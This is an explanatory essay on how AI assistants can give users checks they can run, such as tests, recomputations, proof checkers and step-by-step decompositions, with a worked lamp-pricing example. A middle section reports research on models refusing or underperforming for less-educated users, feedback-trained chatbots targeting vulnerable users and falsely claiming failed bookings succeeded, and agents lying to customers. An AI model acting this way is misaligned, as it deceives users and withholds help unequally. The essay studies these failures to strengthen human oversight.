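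Feng and Boyd-Graber treated the choice among combinations of explanations as a *multi-armed bandit* problem, named after slot machines. A gambler facing several machines with unknown payouts has to divide their money between the one that has paid best so far and those they have hardly tried. Here each combination is a machine, and its payout is a score called expected wins, which estimates how likely a correct answer at that point in the question is to beat an opponent. A correct answer scores 0.3 halfway through a question and only 0.05 at the end.

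In a simplified version of the method, the system picks the combination with the largest value of

*average payout* + *b* / √*n*

where *n* is the number of times it has shown that combination, and *b* sets how much it favours those it has rarely tried. Suppose *b* is 0.16 and a player has answered 36 questions, with these invented results:

| Explanations shown | Times shown | Average payout | Bonus | Total |
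|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted words | 16 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Similar earlier questions | 4 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| Everything | 16 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.22 |

The system shows similar earlier questions because it has tried them only four times, so their true average might be higher than the average so far. If the player answers correctly halfway through the question, this option's average rises to 0.196, its bonus falls to 0.072, and its total of about 0.27 keeps it in first place. If the player earns nothing, the total falls to about 0.21 and the system goes back to highlighted words. The real system predicted the payout from features such as the AI's confidence, the player's accuracy and how early the player tended to answer, so it could apply what it learned from one question to similar ones.

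Feng and Boyd-Graber tested selecting which explanations to show each user. Their participants were twenty Quizbowl enthusiasts, who played 144 questions against each other, and twenty crowdworkers, who each answered sixty questions alone. The enthusiasts did better with selected explanations than with all of them, and also beat the AI playing by itself. Crowdworkers without explanations did much worse than the AI. Selected explanations brought them to about its level, but showing all the explanations worked almost as well.

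The crowdworkers may have had too few questions. With the experts, the system took about sixty questions to settle on a ranking of highlighted words first, then evidence, then alternative guesses. At the start it had favoured the alternative guesses, perhaps because they were the easiest to read. The crowdworkers were also split between the selective system and several comparison groups, so each group was very small. Because the experts and crowdworkers took part in separate experiments, the results do not show whether one system could learn to tell experts from amateurs.

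This method would be hard to use in an ordinary assistant. In a quiz, the right answer is available within seconds, and the system can use it to score the explanation it chose. Nobody tells an assistant a week later whether its answer about the lamp was right, and most users won't ask sixty similar questions.

Users can easily supply their preferences. In *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles*, Foschini, Defresne and colleagues (2025) asked 30 people to choose repeatedly between two explanations of a sudoku step. After each choice, the system updated its estimate of how much that person minded, for example, having to consider additional rows or filled-in cells. When offered an explanation based on these estimates and the shortest one available, people picked the former 25% of the time after 10 choices and 71% of the time after 30.

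That learning was quick, but it didn't cover which explanations help people catch mistakes, because every explanation in the experiment was valid. People are often poor judges of which layout helps them find mistakes, and the owner might well prefer a smooth paragraph about the lamp to eleven numbers and a calculator. A system that learned from this preference would keep supplying paragraphs. By contrast, Feng and Boyd-Graber's system would stop showing an explanation that players enjoyed if it led them to trust wrong guesses.

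Their reward did not make the explanations trustworthy, though. In the draft submitted for review, *Learning to Explain Selectively* warns that one could equally well call such explanations persuasion or even deception, since nothing guarantees that their information is reliable.

### When the estimate works against the user

Some evidence supports the worry that a model could use information about a reader against them. Models have unintentionally given some people worse answers, and training can lead a model to single out people who are easy to exploit.

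Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put short invented biographies in front of multiple-choice questions. The person described might be a neuroscientist from Boston, or a man from a Russian village who likes fishing and has had little schooling. The questions and the correct answers stayed the same. In one of their experiments, three models of the time answered this share of 1,000 science questions correctly:

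| Person in the biography | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No biography | 96.2% | 95.6% | 88.7% |
| American, more educated | 95.4% | 94.1% | 67.4% |
| Iranian, more educated | 96.0% | 94.8% | 77.0% |
| American, less educated | 96.2% | 91.7% | 74.3% |
| Iranian, less educated | 95.4% | 69.3% | 66.0% |

Claude's answers were much worse for the less educated Iranian, while GPT-4's hardly changed. With another set of biographies, GPT-4's accuracy for less educated people fell by two or three points. Llama's answers got worse for every user, including the educated American, so the additional text may have caused more of the drop than the person asking did.

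Claude also refused to answer less educated foreigners 10.9% of the time, compared with 3.6% without a biography. In one refusal it told the user that the terminology "seems outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". It had in effect estimated what the person could understand and withheld an answer that it gave to others. A designer who wants to protect people from answers they can't check could easily cause similar refusals.

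The biographies were caricatures, as Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge, and few people introduce themselves like this before a science question. The models are also long out of date. But later tests have found that cues about the user still change the answers:

- Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, gave Llama 3.3 70B questions from users with 18 different identities. Its accuracy on questions about common misconceptions differed by up to 3.8 percentage points. Its internal signals separated true from false answers about equally well for everyone, which suggests that the identities changed what it wrote more than what it knew.
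- The benchmark *StabilityBench* (2026) found that cues to a user's first language and writing style consistently lowered performance, even in models as recent as the GPT-5 family.
- *Lost in Translation* (2026) found that the quality of English in a request affects the quality of the writing in the response.
- Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, compared users who stated their identity with users whose dialect implied it. Two small open-weight models refused more often when the user stated that he was Black, but hardly ever refused requests in African American or Singaporean English. The answers to dialect requests were also more negative on subjects such as politics and religion.

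The last result makes the problem harder to predict, because a stated identity and an implied one can push a model in opposite directions. These tests differ too much from the 2024 test to show whether models have improved overall.

### Training that singles people out

The models Poole-Dayan and colleagues studied had not been trained to treat these groups differently. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied the effects of training a model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, with another language model playing the users.

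In one setting, simulated users asked a chatbot therapist about harmful urges, such as taking drugs. Most rewarded sensible advice, but a small group, whose descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, rewarded it for encouraging their urges. Even when this group made up only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their urges, while still giving everyone else good advice. It also did so when their descriptions did not mention gullibility.

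The small size of the group does not protect it. If *R*₁ is the average reward from ordinary users and *R*₂ the average from the vulnerable ones, training tries to increase

0.98 *R*₁ + 0.02 *R*₂

A model that treated everyone alike could increase the second term only by reducing the first, which would rarely be worthwhile, but a model that can tell the groups apart can increase both. It would also look safe on average, because even if it misled every vulnerable user, 98% of its conversations would be fine. Williams and colleagues found no difference between this model and the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

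In a second setting, which is closer to the problem of checking, users asked a chatbot to book something, such as a flight, and couldn't see that the booking tool had failed. They tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. When Williams and colleagues used another model to filter these lies out of the training data, the chatbot learned to talk people out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. In the therapy setting, mixing in ordinary safety training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour.

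These experiments used simulated users and fairly small models, and Williams and colleagues designed the simulated ratings to reward bad behaviour. The results show that this kind of training can produce targeting, but not how often it happens in real products. In contrast, the more recent *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) found that customer-service AI agents with an incentive to lie did so about as often to customers who initially trusted them as to those who did not. However, customers' initial trust strongly affected whether the lies were detected and succeeded. An agent can therefore do more harm to trusting people without targeting them.

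### Adapting the check and leaving the answer alone

One way to reduce these dangers is to use the estimate of a person's abilities only to choose the check, and never to write the answer. In symbols, the assistant computes

*answer* = *f*(*question*, *facts*)

*check* = *h*(*question*, *answer*, *user*)

so that nothing about the user's schooling or skills enters *f*. If the assistant then mistook the shop owner for the analyst, the owner would get a useless script but still the right answer about the lamp.

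Williams and colleagues give a reason to think this separation would help. They argue that a model can less easily exploit the paid workers who rate its answers in ordinary training, because it usually has no information about the individual worker. A model that has no information about the user when it writes the answer should have similar difficulty exploiting that user.

Zhang and colleagues built a system that does something like the first half of this. It works in three stages:

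1. It finds statements about the user's identity in the question and removes those that do not affect the correct answer.
2. It answers the question that remains.
3. If personalization is wanted, it rewrites the answer for that person, for example in simpler language, and then compares the two versions. If the meaning has changed, the user gets the original.

The measure of unequal treatment was the average distance between a model's score for each identity and its mean score across identities. For example, scores of 80, 82 and 84 have a mean of 82 and an average distance of 1.33. The first two stages reduced this measure by an average of 77% across models and benchmarks. Just telling the models to ignore identity worked less reliably, and on a safety test it made the differences larger.

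The measure would also improve if everyone got equally bad answers. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared one model's accuracy with its accuracy when no identity was present, and found them almost identical (80.5% and 80.3% on the questions about misconceptions). In the third stage, they adapted the reading level for high-school students and people with PhDs while keeping the differences in answer quality small. They did not test whether either group could check the answers better.

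It isn't always clear which facts about a person to leave out. If someone asks what it means when a woman has short hair, the word "woman" belongs in the question, but the system once removed it. In the lamp example, the dates of the owner's holidays belong in *f* because they change the answer, while the fact that the owner doesn't program belongs only in *h*. A person's writing style is harder to separate. The system removes only explicit statements of identity, and results from *StabilityBench* suggest that subtler cues matter too.

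Simpler wording can also change an answer by accident. "Sales were no higher after the price cut" might become "the price cut did nothing", which is a stronger claim, since sales might have fallen without the cut. The owner needs this caveat as much as the analyst does, but the assistant could drop it if only the conclusion had to stay the same. The numbers, caveats and degree of confidence should therefore stay the same too.

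A more serious weakness is that the check itself can mislead. Suppose the assistant wrongly tells everyone that the price cut raised sales by 15%, and gives the owner the two averages and a calculator sum to confirm it. The owner can easily do the sum, and it comes out right, but the check hides the error because it leaves out the holidays. If developers reward the assistant when users accept its answers, it may learn to choose checks like this one, a danger of any training on human approval. Developers would need to reward it when users judge answers correctly, whether the answers are right or wrong. Letting every user open every check would also help, because the analyst could see what the owner was given and notice the omission.

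No study described here tests the whole rule with real people judging right and wrong answers. Feng and Boyd-Graber came closest, because every player saw the AI's guess and only the explanations varied. Siyan and colleagues changed the explanations and the level of technical detail together, so their results provide little evidence about changing the check alone. The rule still seems a sensible default, because it reduces the harm from a wrong guess about the user.

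Users should be able to correct that guess. Siyan and colleagues recommend letting people adjust things like answer length themselves, since what suits them depends on the task and the time they have. A visible choice between "show me the numbers" and "show me the script" would be an easy way to do this. The assistant would still need to make its own estimate, since the owner might choose the script just because it looks thorough.

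Privacy is another reason to keep the estimate small. A record that someone can't check medical claims also identifies them as easy to mislead about medicine. Poole-Dayan and colleagues warned that features which remember users across conversations could make unequal treatment worse. Such a record may also go out of date quickly. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) found that people's susceptibility to manipulative answers changed with the framing, such as appeals to authority, and concluded that it is not necessarily a fixed trait.

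An assistant with no memory would have to ask again each time, and could not learn over sixty rounds as the Quizbowl system did. A reasonable compromise is a short note that the user can read, edit and delete, such as "has the sales records, does not program". That is enough to choose a check for the lamp without recording the person's education, nationality or first language.

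## Giving the user a test to run

The strongest check an assistant can offer is a test the user can run without having to trust the model. For example, the user can recompute an average on a calculator, which gives the same result no matter who suggested the calculation. An explanation lacks this independence because it comes from the same model that may have gotten the answer wrong.

But the model often chooses the test, and it may choose one that a wrong answer would pass too. Suppose an answer has a 20% chance of being wrong, a right answer always passes the test, and a wrong one fails with probability *d*. After a pass, the chance that the answer is wrong is

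0.2 × (1 − *d*) / (0.2 × (1 − *d*) + 0.8)

If *d* is 0.9, this comes to 2.4%. If *d* is 0.1, it is still 18%, and the user has learned almost nothing.

| Kind of test | Example | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Run code on a case with a known result | Run a payroll script for one employee whose payslip is correct | Whether it works for other employees |
| Recompute a figure another way | Add up the till receipts instead of the spreadsheet | Any error that both methods share |
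| Try a special case | Put *x* = 0 into both sides of a claimed equation | Whether the equation holds for other values |
| Observe something in the world | Put the lamp back to its old price for a while | Whatever else changed at the same time |
| Check a counterexample | Put given numbers into a formula and see a general rule fail | Whether it is the rule the user had in mind |
| Run a proof checker | Let a program confirm every step of a formal proof | Whether the formal statement says what the user meant |

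### Two tests for the lamp

The assistant could ask the owner to average sales for weeks 14 to 26, leaving out the weeks in which a holiday fell. The result should be near 230 if the price cut raised ordinary sales by 15%, and near 200 if the holidays account for the rise. The owner gets 199, so the rise came from the holidays.

The owner should choose the weeks from the calendar, not the sales figures, because leaving out the two best weeks lowers the average of any period. The assistant should also state both possible results in advance, so the owner knows what 199 means.

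The analyst can fit a model in which *after* is 1 from week 14 onwards and *holiday* is 1 in a holiday week:

*sales* = *a* + *b* × *after* + *h* × *holiday*

A few lines of Python compare this model with one that ignores holidays:

```python
import pandas as pd
import statsmodels.formula.api as smf

d = pd.read_csv("sales.csv")   # columns: week, sales, holiday (1 or 0)
d["after"] = (d["week"] >= 14).astype(int)
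print(smf.ols("sales ~ after", d).fit().params)
fit = smf.ols("sales ~ after + holiday", d).fit()
print(fit.params, fit.conf_int())
```

Without the holiday variable, *b* is 30, which corresponds to the assistant's 15%. Adding the variable lowers *b* to −0.9 and gives an *h* of about 201. The last line also prints a 95% interval for *b*. If weekly sales typically differ from the model's prediction by 15, the interval runs from about −14 to 12. The data are then compatible with anything from a 7% fall to a 6% rise, which the owner's single average does not show.

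Neither test can show what sales would have been without the price cut. To find out, the owner could flip a coin each week to choose between the two prices, then compare the results. That would be better evidence, but it would take several months and could cost more than the answer is worth.

### Agreeing on examples before accepting code

Only about 3% of the researchers O'Brien and colleagues surveyed mentioned automated tests, perhaps partly because writing them takes work. An AI can write the tests and ask the person whether the expected results are right. *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes TiCoder, a system that does this before showing any code.

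Suppose the shop owner asks for a program that gives free delivery on orders over $50. The AI writes five candidate programs. A customer then orders goods for $55 with a $10 coupon. Two of the programs look at the price before the discount and deliver free, while three look at the price after it and charge. TiCoder looks for examples like this one, on which the candidates disagree. It scores each example by

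min(*agree*, *disagree*) / max(*agree*, *disagree*)

where *agree* is the number of candidates that give the proposed result and *disagree* the number that do not. The coupon order scores 2/3. An order of $90 without a coupon scores 0, because all five programs treat it alike. TiCoder therefore asks about the coupon order, and if the owner says that delivery should not be free, it discards the two programs that disagree with the owner. *Intent Formalization* (2026) gives a similar example, in which one question settles whether a list of shared elements should keep duplicates.

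Fakhoury and colleagues tried this on 15 programmers from Microsoft and universities. Each programmer did three short tasks, using a different assistant for each. Every task came with five programs, written by GPT-3.5 or taken from the benchmark, and only one was correct. One assistant showed all five. Another first asked whether two proposed test results were right, and the third asked people to supply the results.

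| | Programs only | Judge proposed results | Supply results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Mental workload (0–100) | 45.5 | 28.0 | 29.5 |
| Average time in seconds | 328 | 284 | 254 |

The rise from 40% to 84% was statistically significant, as were both falls in workload. The other differences in accuracy and time were not.

People made more mistakes when they had to supply results. One task was to find the smallest missing number in a sorted list, starting from 0. Everyone who saw the list 1, 2, 4, 6 with the proposed result 0 correctly accepted it. Half of those who had to give the result themselves wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might also have accepted 3 if the AI had proposed it. After such a mistake, the system discards every correct program, so users need a way to skip an example they are unsure about.

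In *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023) made running code easier. Their editor showed each variable's value next to the line that produced it and updated the values whenever the code changed. Eight participants had this display, and nine had to run the code and print values themselves.

One task was to find the most common pair of letters in a string, taking the alphabetically first pair in a tie. None of the five suggested programs handled ties correctly. Three people without the display accepted one anyway. One of them never ran it, and the other two tried a single program on the supplied string. One of those two had trusted an incorrect comment in the code that it settled ties alphabetically. Five of the eight people with the display noticed the tie because they could see two pairs with the same count.

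On a second task, three people without the display ran out of time before judging the suggestions. All six failures were therefore in the group without the display, but with so few participants the difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.206). Both studies used models that are now several generations old and gave programmers small, self-contained tasks.

### Tests for people who do not program

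Many people who now create software cannot read its code. *From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 162 people who write programs by describing them to an AI, with equal numbers of non-developers, novices and professionals. All three groups tended to judge code by running it. Non-developers were more likely to give up on an error because they could not understand the code. They were also the only group in which some people never checked it, while about 45% of professionals said they always checked it. Much of the difference seems to come from practice, since people who spent more time coding without AI checked more often.

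A person who cannot read code can still use a program and see what it does. *Recursively Testing and Vibe Debugging a Google AI Studio Generated Vibe-Coded Database* (2026) describes a two-person team testing a database application that Google's AI had built. One of the two, a non-developer, did about 80% of the work. The team found errors in both the design and the code, although the AI tool had stated at every step that it had verified the code.

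Data analyses are harder to test this way, because the user often does not know what the right result looks like. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) showed ten marketing and sales professionals plain-language descriptions of how an AI had analyzed 27 weeks of sales. The researchers warned them that the AI often made mistakes and offered a bonus for finding them. In one task the AI explained sudden peaks in sales without considering holidays, and most participants missed this, even though they knew about marketing. The shop owner might easily miss it too. A test that begins by asking for the holiday dates would make the owner use what they know about holidays, though Virk and Liu did not try such a test.

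Asking novices to write their own tests seems less promising. *Can AI Guide Testing Without Generating Tests?* (2026) compared a general AI assistant with a tutor that only commented on novice programmers' tests. The novices found the general assistant more helpful, but most measures of test quality did not differ significantly. Some novices needed more explanation before they could turn advice about a gap in their tests into a working test. In *How Students Use Generative AI for Software Testing* (2025), the most common errors in tests that students produced with ChatGPT were subtly wrong expected results. An assistant can at least spare users the programming by writing the test and asking them a question such as "should this customer pay for delivery?"

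*Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (Yuan, Lu et al., 2026) compared TiCoder with a system that translates the whole program into structured English and asks the user about suspicious lines. The main study had eight participants, with one programmer and one non-programmer trying each method on each of eight tasks. Participants found the English version less work than TiCoder and were more confident in the resulting code. The English version can also reveal a choice that no test covered, such as dropping records with missing values. But it can give the user many questions to answer. With GPT-5.4, it produced an average of 86 per task on a set of finance problems. Eight people are too few to show which approach suits non-programmers better.

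### Checking the Jacobian counterexample

In mathematics, a short calculation can sometimes settle a question that took decades to answer. The Jacobian conjecture is about polynomial maps. With three variables, such a map turns three numbers (*x*, *y*, *z*) into three others using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The *Jacobian determinant* measures how much the map stretches volume near a point. If it is not zero, the map can be reversed close to that point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the map can be reversed as a whole.

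In July 2026, as *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026) reports, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, found a counterexample using Claude Fable 5. The map has three outputs:

- *F*₁ = (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)
- *F*₂ = *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
- *F*₃ = 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The first step is to show that two different inputs give the same output. If *x* and *y* are 0 and *z* is −1/4, every term except *z* vanishes, so the output is (−1/4, 0, 0). Now take *x* = 1, *y* = −3/2 and *z* = 13/2. Then 1 + *xy* and 4 + 3*xy* are both −1/2, and

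- *F*₁ = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4
- *F*₂ = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
- *F*₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

The output is again (−1/4, 0, 0). The input (−1, 3/2, 13/2) gives the same output too. Nobody can reverse the map at this output, because it does not determine which input it came from.

The second step is to show that the determinant is the same everywhere. The user works out how fast each output changes with each input, arranges the nine results in a square and calculates its determinant. Near (0, 0, 0) the outputs behave like *z*, *y* and 2*x*, so the rows are (0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 0), and the determinant is −2. This covers only one point, so the user also has to expand the full expression for the determinant and check that every term containing *x*, *y* or *z* cancels, leaving −2.

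Anyone comfortable with fractions can do the first step. The second needs some calculus, or software that does algebra. The page *Jacobian conjecture solution* gives a few lines of Mathematica code for this. Testing random points also works well. The determinant has degree at most 18, so if it were not always −2, a point whose coordinates are whole numbers drawn at random from 1 to 1,800 would give −2 at most 1% of the time.

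Finding the map was much harder than checking it. Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, notes that about 1,300 coefficients of the determinant have to vanish, while a general polynomial of this kind has only 120 coefficients to adjust. He concludes that brute force would be very unlikely to find such a map, but calls the check "extremely quick". The check relies on the user's knowledge, or a textbook, only for the statement of the conjecture.

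Asking a model would have been a worse check. *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* reports that Claude, when asked about the conjecture a couple of days later, replied that nobody had found a counterexample. By then, *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) had used the proof checker Isabelle to confirm that the map is a counterexample.

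### What a proof checker leaves to the reader

A single counterexample can refute a general rule, but proving a rule may take thousands of steps. A *proof checker* such as Lean verifies each step mechanically, so the reader does not have to trust the AI that wrote the proof or understand how it works. The reader still has to check that the proof contains no extra assumptions and no "sorry", the word Lean uses for a missing step, and that the formal statement matches what they meant.

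*Formal Conjectures* (2026) calls a formal statement that does not match its intended meaning a *misformalization*. The translation may be wrong, or the original may leave out a detail or fail to say what its author meant. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025), a missing pair of parentheses made a true inequality impossible to prove. In another statement, three extra assumptions made a competition problem easier. The second error is harder to notice because the statement can still be proved.

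AI models do not reliably find these errors themselves. *AI4SLT* (2026) describes three false formal statements that survived several rounds of checking by an AI. The AI kept failing to prove them and proposed larger and larger rewrites, until a person constructed counterexamples. The paper recommends that people review every statement before the AI tries to prove it, and that they suspect the statement if the proof keeps failing.

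The part the reader has to check can be short. *LeanMarathon* (2026) keeps the target statements in a separate file, while the proofs run from about 4,000 to 14,600 lines. But a short statement can still be hard to judge. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes a problem whose published wording was too vague to show what the mathematician Paul Erdős had intended, and a proof checker cannot determine what he meant.

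People may also assume that a checked Lean proof guarantees the written argument that comes with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a true claim with a faulty proof: that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². Substituting *x* = 0 shows the mistake, since the original gives 1 and the factored form gives −1. ChatGPT wrote a Lean proof with the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and Lean accepted it. This proved the claim, but the written proof was still wrong.

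This also happens in research. In *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026), an AI prover silently repaired a gap in a proof by ChatGPT, and the human authors discovered the gap only after the Lean version was complete. Bastounis and colleagues compared OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, with its Lean version. The Lean version proves the main theorem, that solutions can break down in finite time. But one estimate in the written proof requires four extra derivatives of a function, and the nearest Lean result is weaker because it requires five. Bastounis and colleagues do not say the written estimate is false, but anyone who wants to use it elsewhere cannot rely on Lean for it.

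### When a wrong answer passes

The same misunderstanding can get into both an answer and its test. For example, a shop owner may want the $50 minimum for free delivery to apply after discounts, while the AI assumes it applies before them. The AI may then write a program that doesn't charge for delivery when a coupon brings an order below $50, and a test that expects free delivery. The test will pass, and the owner will lose the delivery fee on every such order.

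Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how often this kind of test misses an error. They collected faulty programs written by five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and had the same models write tests. Tests written in the same conversation, after the faulty program, caught about 14% of the faults. Tests written in a new conversation from the task description alone caught about 25%. By the formula above, passing a test from the same conversation would lower a 20% chance of error only to 18%, and passing one from a new conversation would lower it to 16%. The study selected faults that were hard to catch, so tests would do better on ordinary errors.

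Common signs of thorough testing did not reveal the problem. The tests usually ran more than 95% of the program's lines, however the models had written them. Asking Claude Haiku 4.5 to question and revise its tests nearly doubled their number, but they still caught fewer faults than tests written from the description alone. Working out the expected result without looking at the program or the AI's explanation reveals a shared mistake. For the coupon order, the owner can do this by working out what they would charge the customer at the till.

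Tests can also pass because they cover only easy cases. A $20 order and a $90 order, both without coupons, would not distinguish the two delivery programs. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) reports that a high pass rate did not guarantee correct code, based on a manual inspection of 212 AI-written changes to open-source projects. One way to expose a weak test is to deliberately put a mistake into the program and run the test again; if the test still passes, it cannot detect that mistake.

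The analyst can do the reverse with the lamp script by adding 30 sales to every week from week 14 onwards in a copy of the data. The estimate *b* should rise by exactly 30, from about −1 to about 29. If it does not, the script would have missed a real effect of the price cut, so its original result near zero is weak evidence that the cut had no effect.

Finally, a test may work but produce a result that the user cannot interpret. In Virk and Liu's survey, the AI recommended one sales forecast over another because its mean squared error was lower, at about 133,936,095. This is the average of the squared differences between predicted and actual sales, and few people can tell whether that figure is good. Its square root, about 11,573, is in the same units as sales, and dividing that by average sales would show roughly how far off the forecast tends to be as a percentage. To find out whether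 a result will be useful, an assistant can ask the user before the test which result would make them reject the answer. If the user does not know, the assistant should explain the possible results in the user's own terms or offer a different test.

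## Breaking an answer into steps that can be checked one by one

Many answers come with nothing to run. They rest on an argument, and the user has to find out which part of it, if any, is wrong. An assistant can make this easier by writing out every claim that the conclusion depends on. The answer about the lamp, that the price cut raised sales by 15%, depends on three:

| Claim | What the owner can check it against | True? |
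|---|---|---|
| Sales averaged 200 a week in weeks 1–13 | Sales records and a calculator | Yes |
| Sales averaged 230 a week in weeks 14–26 | Sales records and a calculator | Yes |
| Nothing else that affects sales changed between the two periods | The calendar and the owner's memory | No, two of the later weeks were holiday weeks |

If all three were true, the conclusion would follow, because 230 is 15% more than 200. Only the claim that nothing else changed is false, and the original answer never stated it. Once it is written down, the owner can reject it without any statistics.

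A poor split would list only the two averages and the division, which are all correct. Numbering the sentences of the original answer would be no better, because it changes only the style.

### Rules for a good split

Each claim should be small enough for the user to check without relying on the others. "Seasonally adjusted sales rose by 15%" is too big, because it combines an average, an adjustment and a choice of method. A user who doubts the figure can't tell which of these to check.

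In an early experiment on scalable oversight, the research organisation Ought (2020) had people judge arguments about film reviews one step at a time. An expert read a whole review, made a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false, and supported the claim with smaller claims and short quotations. A second expert added quotations that counted against the claim. Judges who had not read the review each saw a single step and estimated how likely it was to hold, and an argument passed only if every step passed.

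Judges who saw only the main claim could not tell true claims from false ones. Ought tried several ways of combining judgements of the individual steps. The one that turned out to work best rejected 24 of the 25 false claims, but also 14 of the 24 true ones. The others did worse, partly because people disagreed widely about the same step. One of them accepted nine false claims. Overly complex steps contributed to eight of those nine failures. In eight, the judges also overlooked that key evidence was missing.

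Besides checking each smaller claim, a user has to ask whether the conclusion must be true if all of them are. For example, the conclusion of one argument was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement was reaching the world even though China had banned the film. The smaller claims included that the reviewer emphasised the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history.

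The assistant should also state its assumptions specifically enough that they could be proved wrong. "No holiday fell in weeks 14–26" is more useful than "assuming normal conditions" because the owner can check it in a minute.

Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, tested this approach with 18 people who regularly analysed data in Python. They compared an ordinary chat assistant with two tools that listed the AI's assumptions and let people edit them. One tool showed the assumptions step by step, and the other showed them all at once, followed by a plan and the code. The researchers chose tasks on which the AI always failed without help.

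Participants found it easier to check the AI's work with the two new tools. One said that when they could not edit the assumptions, they would "just go with it as opposed to being critical". But in 31 of 108 attempts, people declared a task finished when it still contained an error. This happened 13 times with the chat assistant, 10 times with the plan and 8 times with the steps, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Stating assumptions may therefore help people feel they have checked an answer more than it helps them find errors, although the experiment was too small to rule out a real benefit.

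Finally, the assistant should mark the riskiest step, the one most likely to be wrong in a way that would change the conclusion. Many users will check only one step. If one of ten steps is false, a user who picks a step at random will find the error 10% of the time. An assistant that marks the false step half the time raises that to 50% for users who check the marked step. In the lamp answer, the assistant should mark "nothing else changed", because it has the sales figures but no evidence about anything else.

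A mark can also make the other steps look safe, and a model that has made a mistake may be wrong about where it is. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) avoids this problem by choosing checks at random. In its example, an AI draws up a conference schedule, and an organiser checks one of the schedule's *J* requirements at random, for instance that a speaker is free at a certain time. If the schedule breaks any requirement, the check finds the problem with probability at least 1/*J*, whatever the AI writes to defend the schedule.

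With 20 requirements, a random check has a 5% chance of finding a single conflict. Because random checks can repeat, someone who made 20 of them would miss the conflict 36% of the time, while someone who went through the list once would find it. Random checks are mainly useful for answers too long to check completely. For a shorter answer, a sensible compromise is to check the marked step and one other that the user picks.

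### How many steps to use

More steps are not always better. Zhang and colleagues point out that people make mistakes when checking, so each additional check is another chance to reject a right answer as well as a wrong one.

A simplified version of their argument shows how easy each step has to be. Suppose a user correctly accepts a true step with probability *q*, makes mistakes independently, and rejects the answer if any step seems wrong. A right answer with *n* steps then survives with probability

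*q*ⁿ

Suppose a user correctly accepts each of *n* correct steps independently with probability *q*, and would correctly accept the whole answer at once with probability *r*. Splitting the answer into steps leads the user to accept more correct answers only if *q* is greater than the *n*th root of *r*. When *r* is 0.7, *q* has to be above 93% for five steps and above 98% for twenty. Ought rejected many true claims, which is consistent with this, since its longer arguments averaged about four steps and one apparent flaw was enough for an argument to be rejected.

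A person's effort is also limited, so adding more checks leaves less effort for each one. Zhang and colleagues give an example about multiplying two matrices (grids of numbers). Five small random checks kept both kinds of error within set limits, while redoing the whole multiplication with the same total effort did not. They assumed the figures for human effort, and no people took part.

Some arguments are less convincing when broken into parts. A critic might spend two paragraphs describing scenes that together show how innovative a film is, without ever saying so directly. Ought's experts struggled to support true claims like this with short quotations, and the judges often rejected them. When an assistant judges the tone of a letter or the quality of an essay, it may do better to show the user the whole passage.

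### Measuring how much a split helps

An answer can be split in many ways, and it is hard to tell in advance which will help. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, therefore measured how well people did with each split. They used incorrect programs that GPT-4 had written for programming contests, and divided them into short functions, each with a description of its task.

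They defined the *assistive value* of a split as

*η* = ∫₀ᵀ *eval*(*A*ₜ) d*t*

where *A*ₜ is the program after a person has spent time *t* repairing it, *eval* is the share of test cases that it passes, and *T* is the total time. If you draw a graph of the program's quality over time, the integral is the area under the line.

Suppose a program passes 40% of its tests at first and someone has 30 minutes to repair it. With one split, they fix it completely after 10 minutes, so the value is 10 × 0.4 + 20 × 1 = 24. With another, they need 25 minutes, so the value is 25 × 0.4 + 5 × 1 = 15. If they never improve it, the value is 12. Both repairs end with the same program, but the first split scores higher because the person finished sooner.

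Wen and colleagues then used this measure to teach a model to produce better splits:

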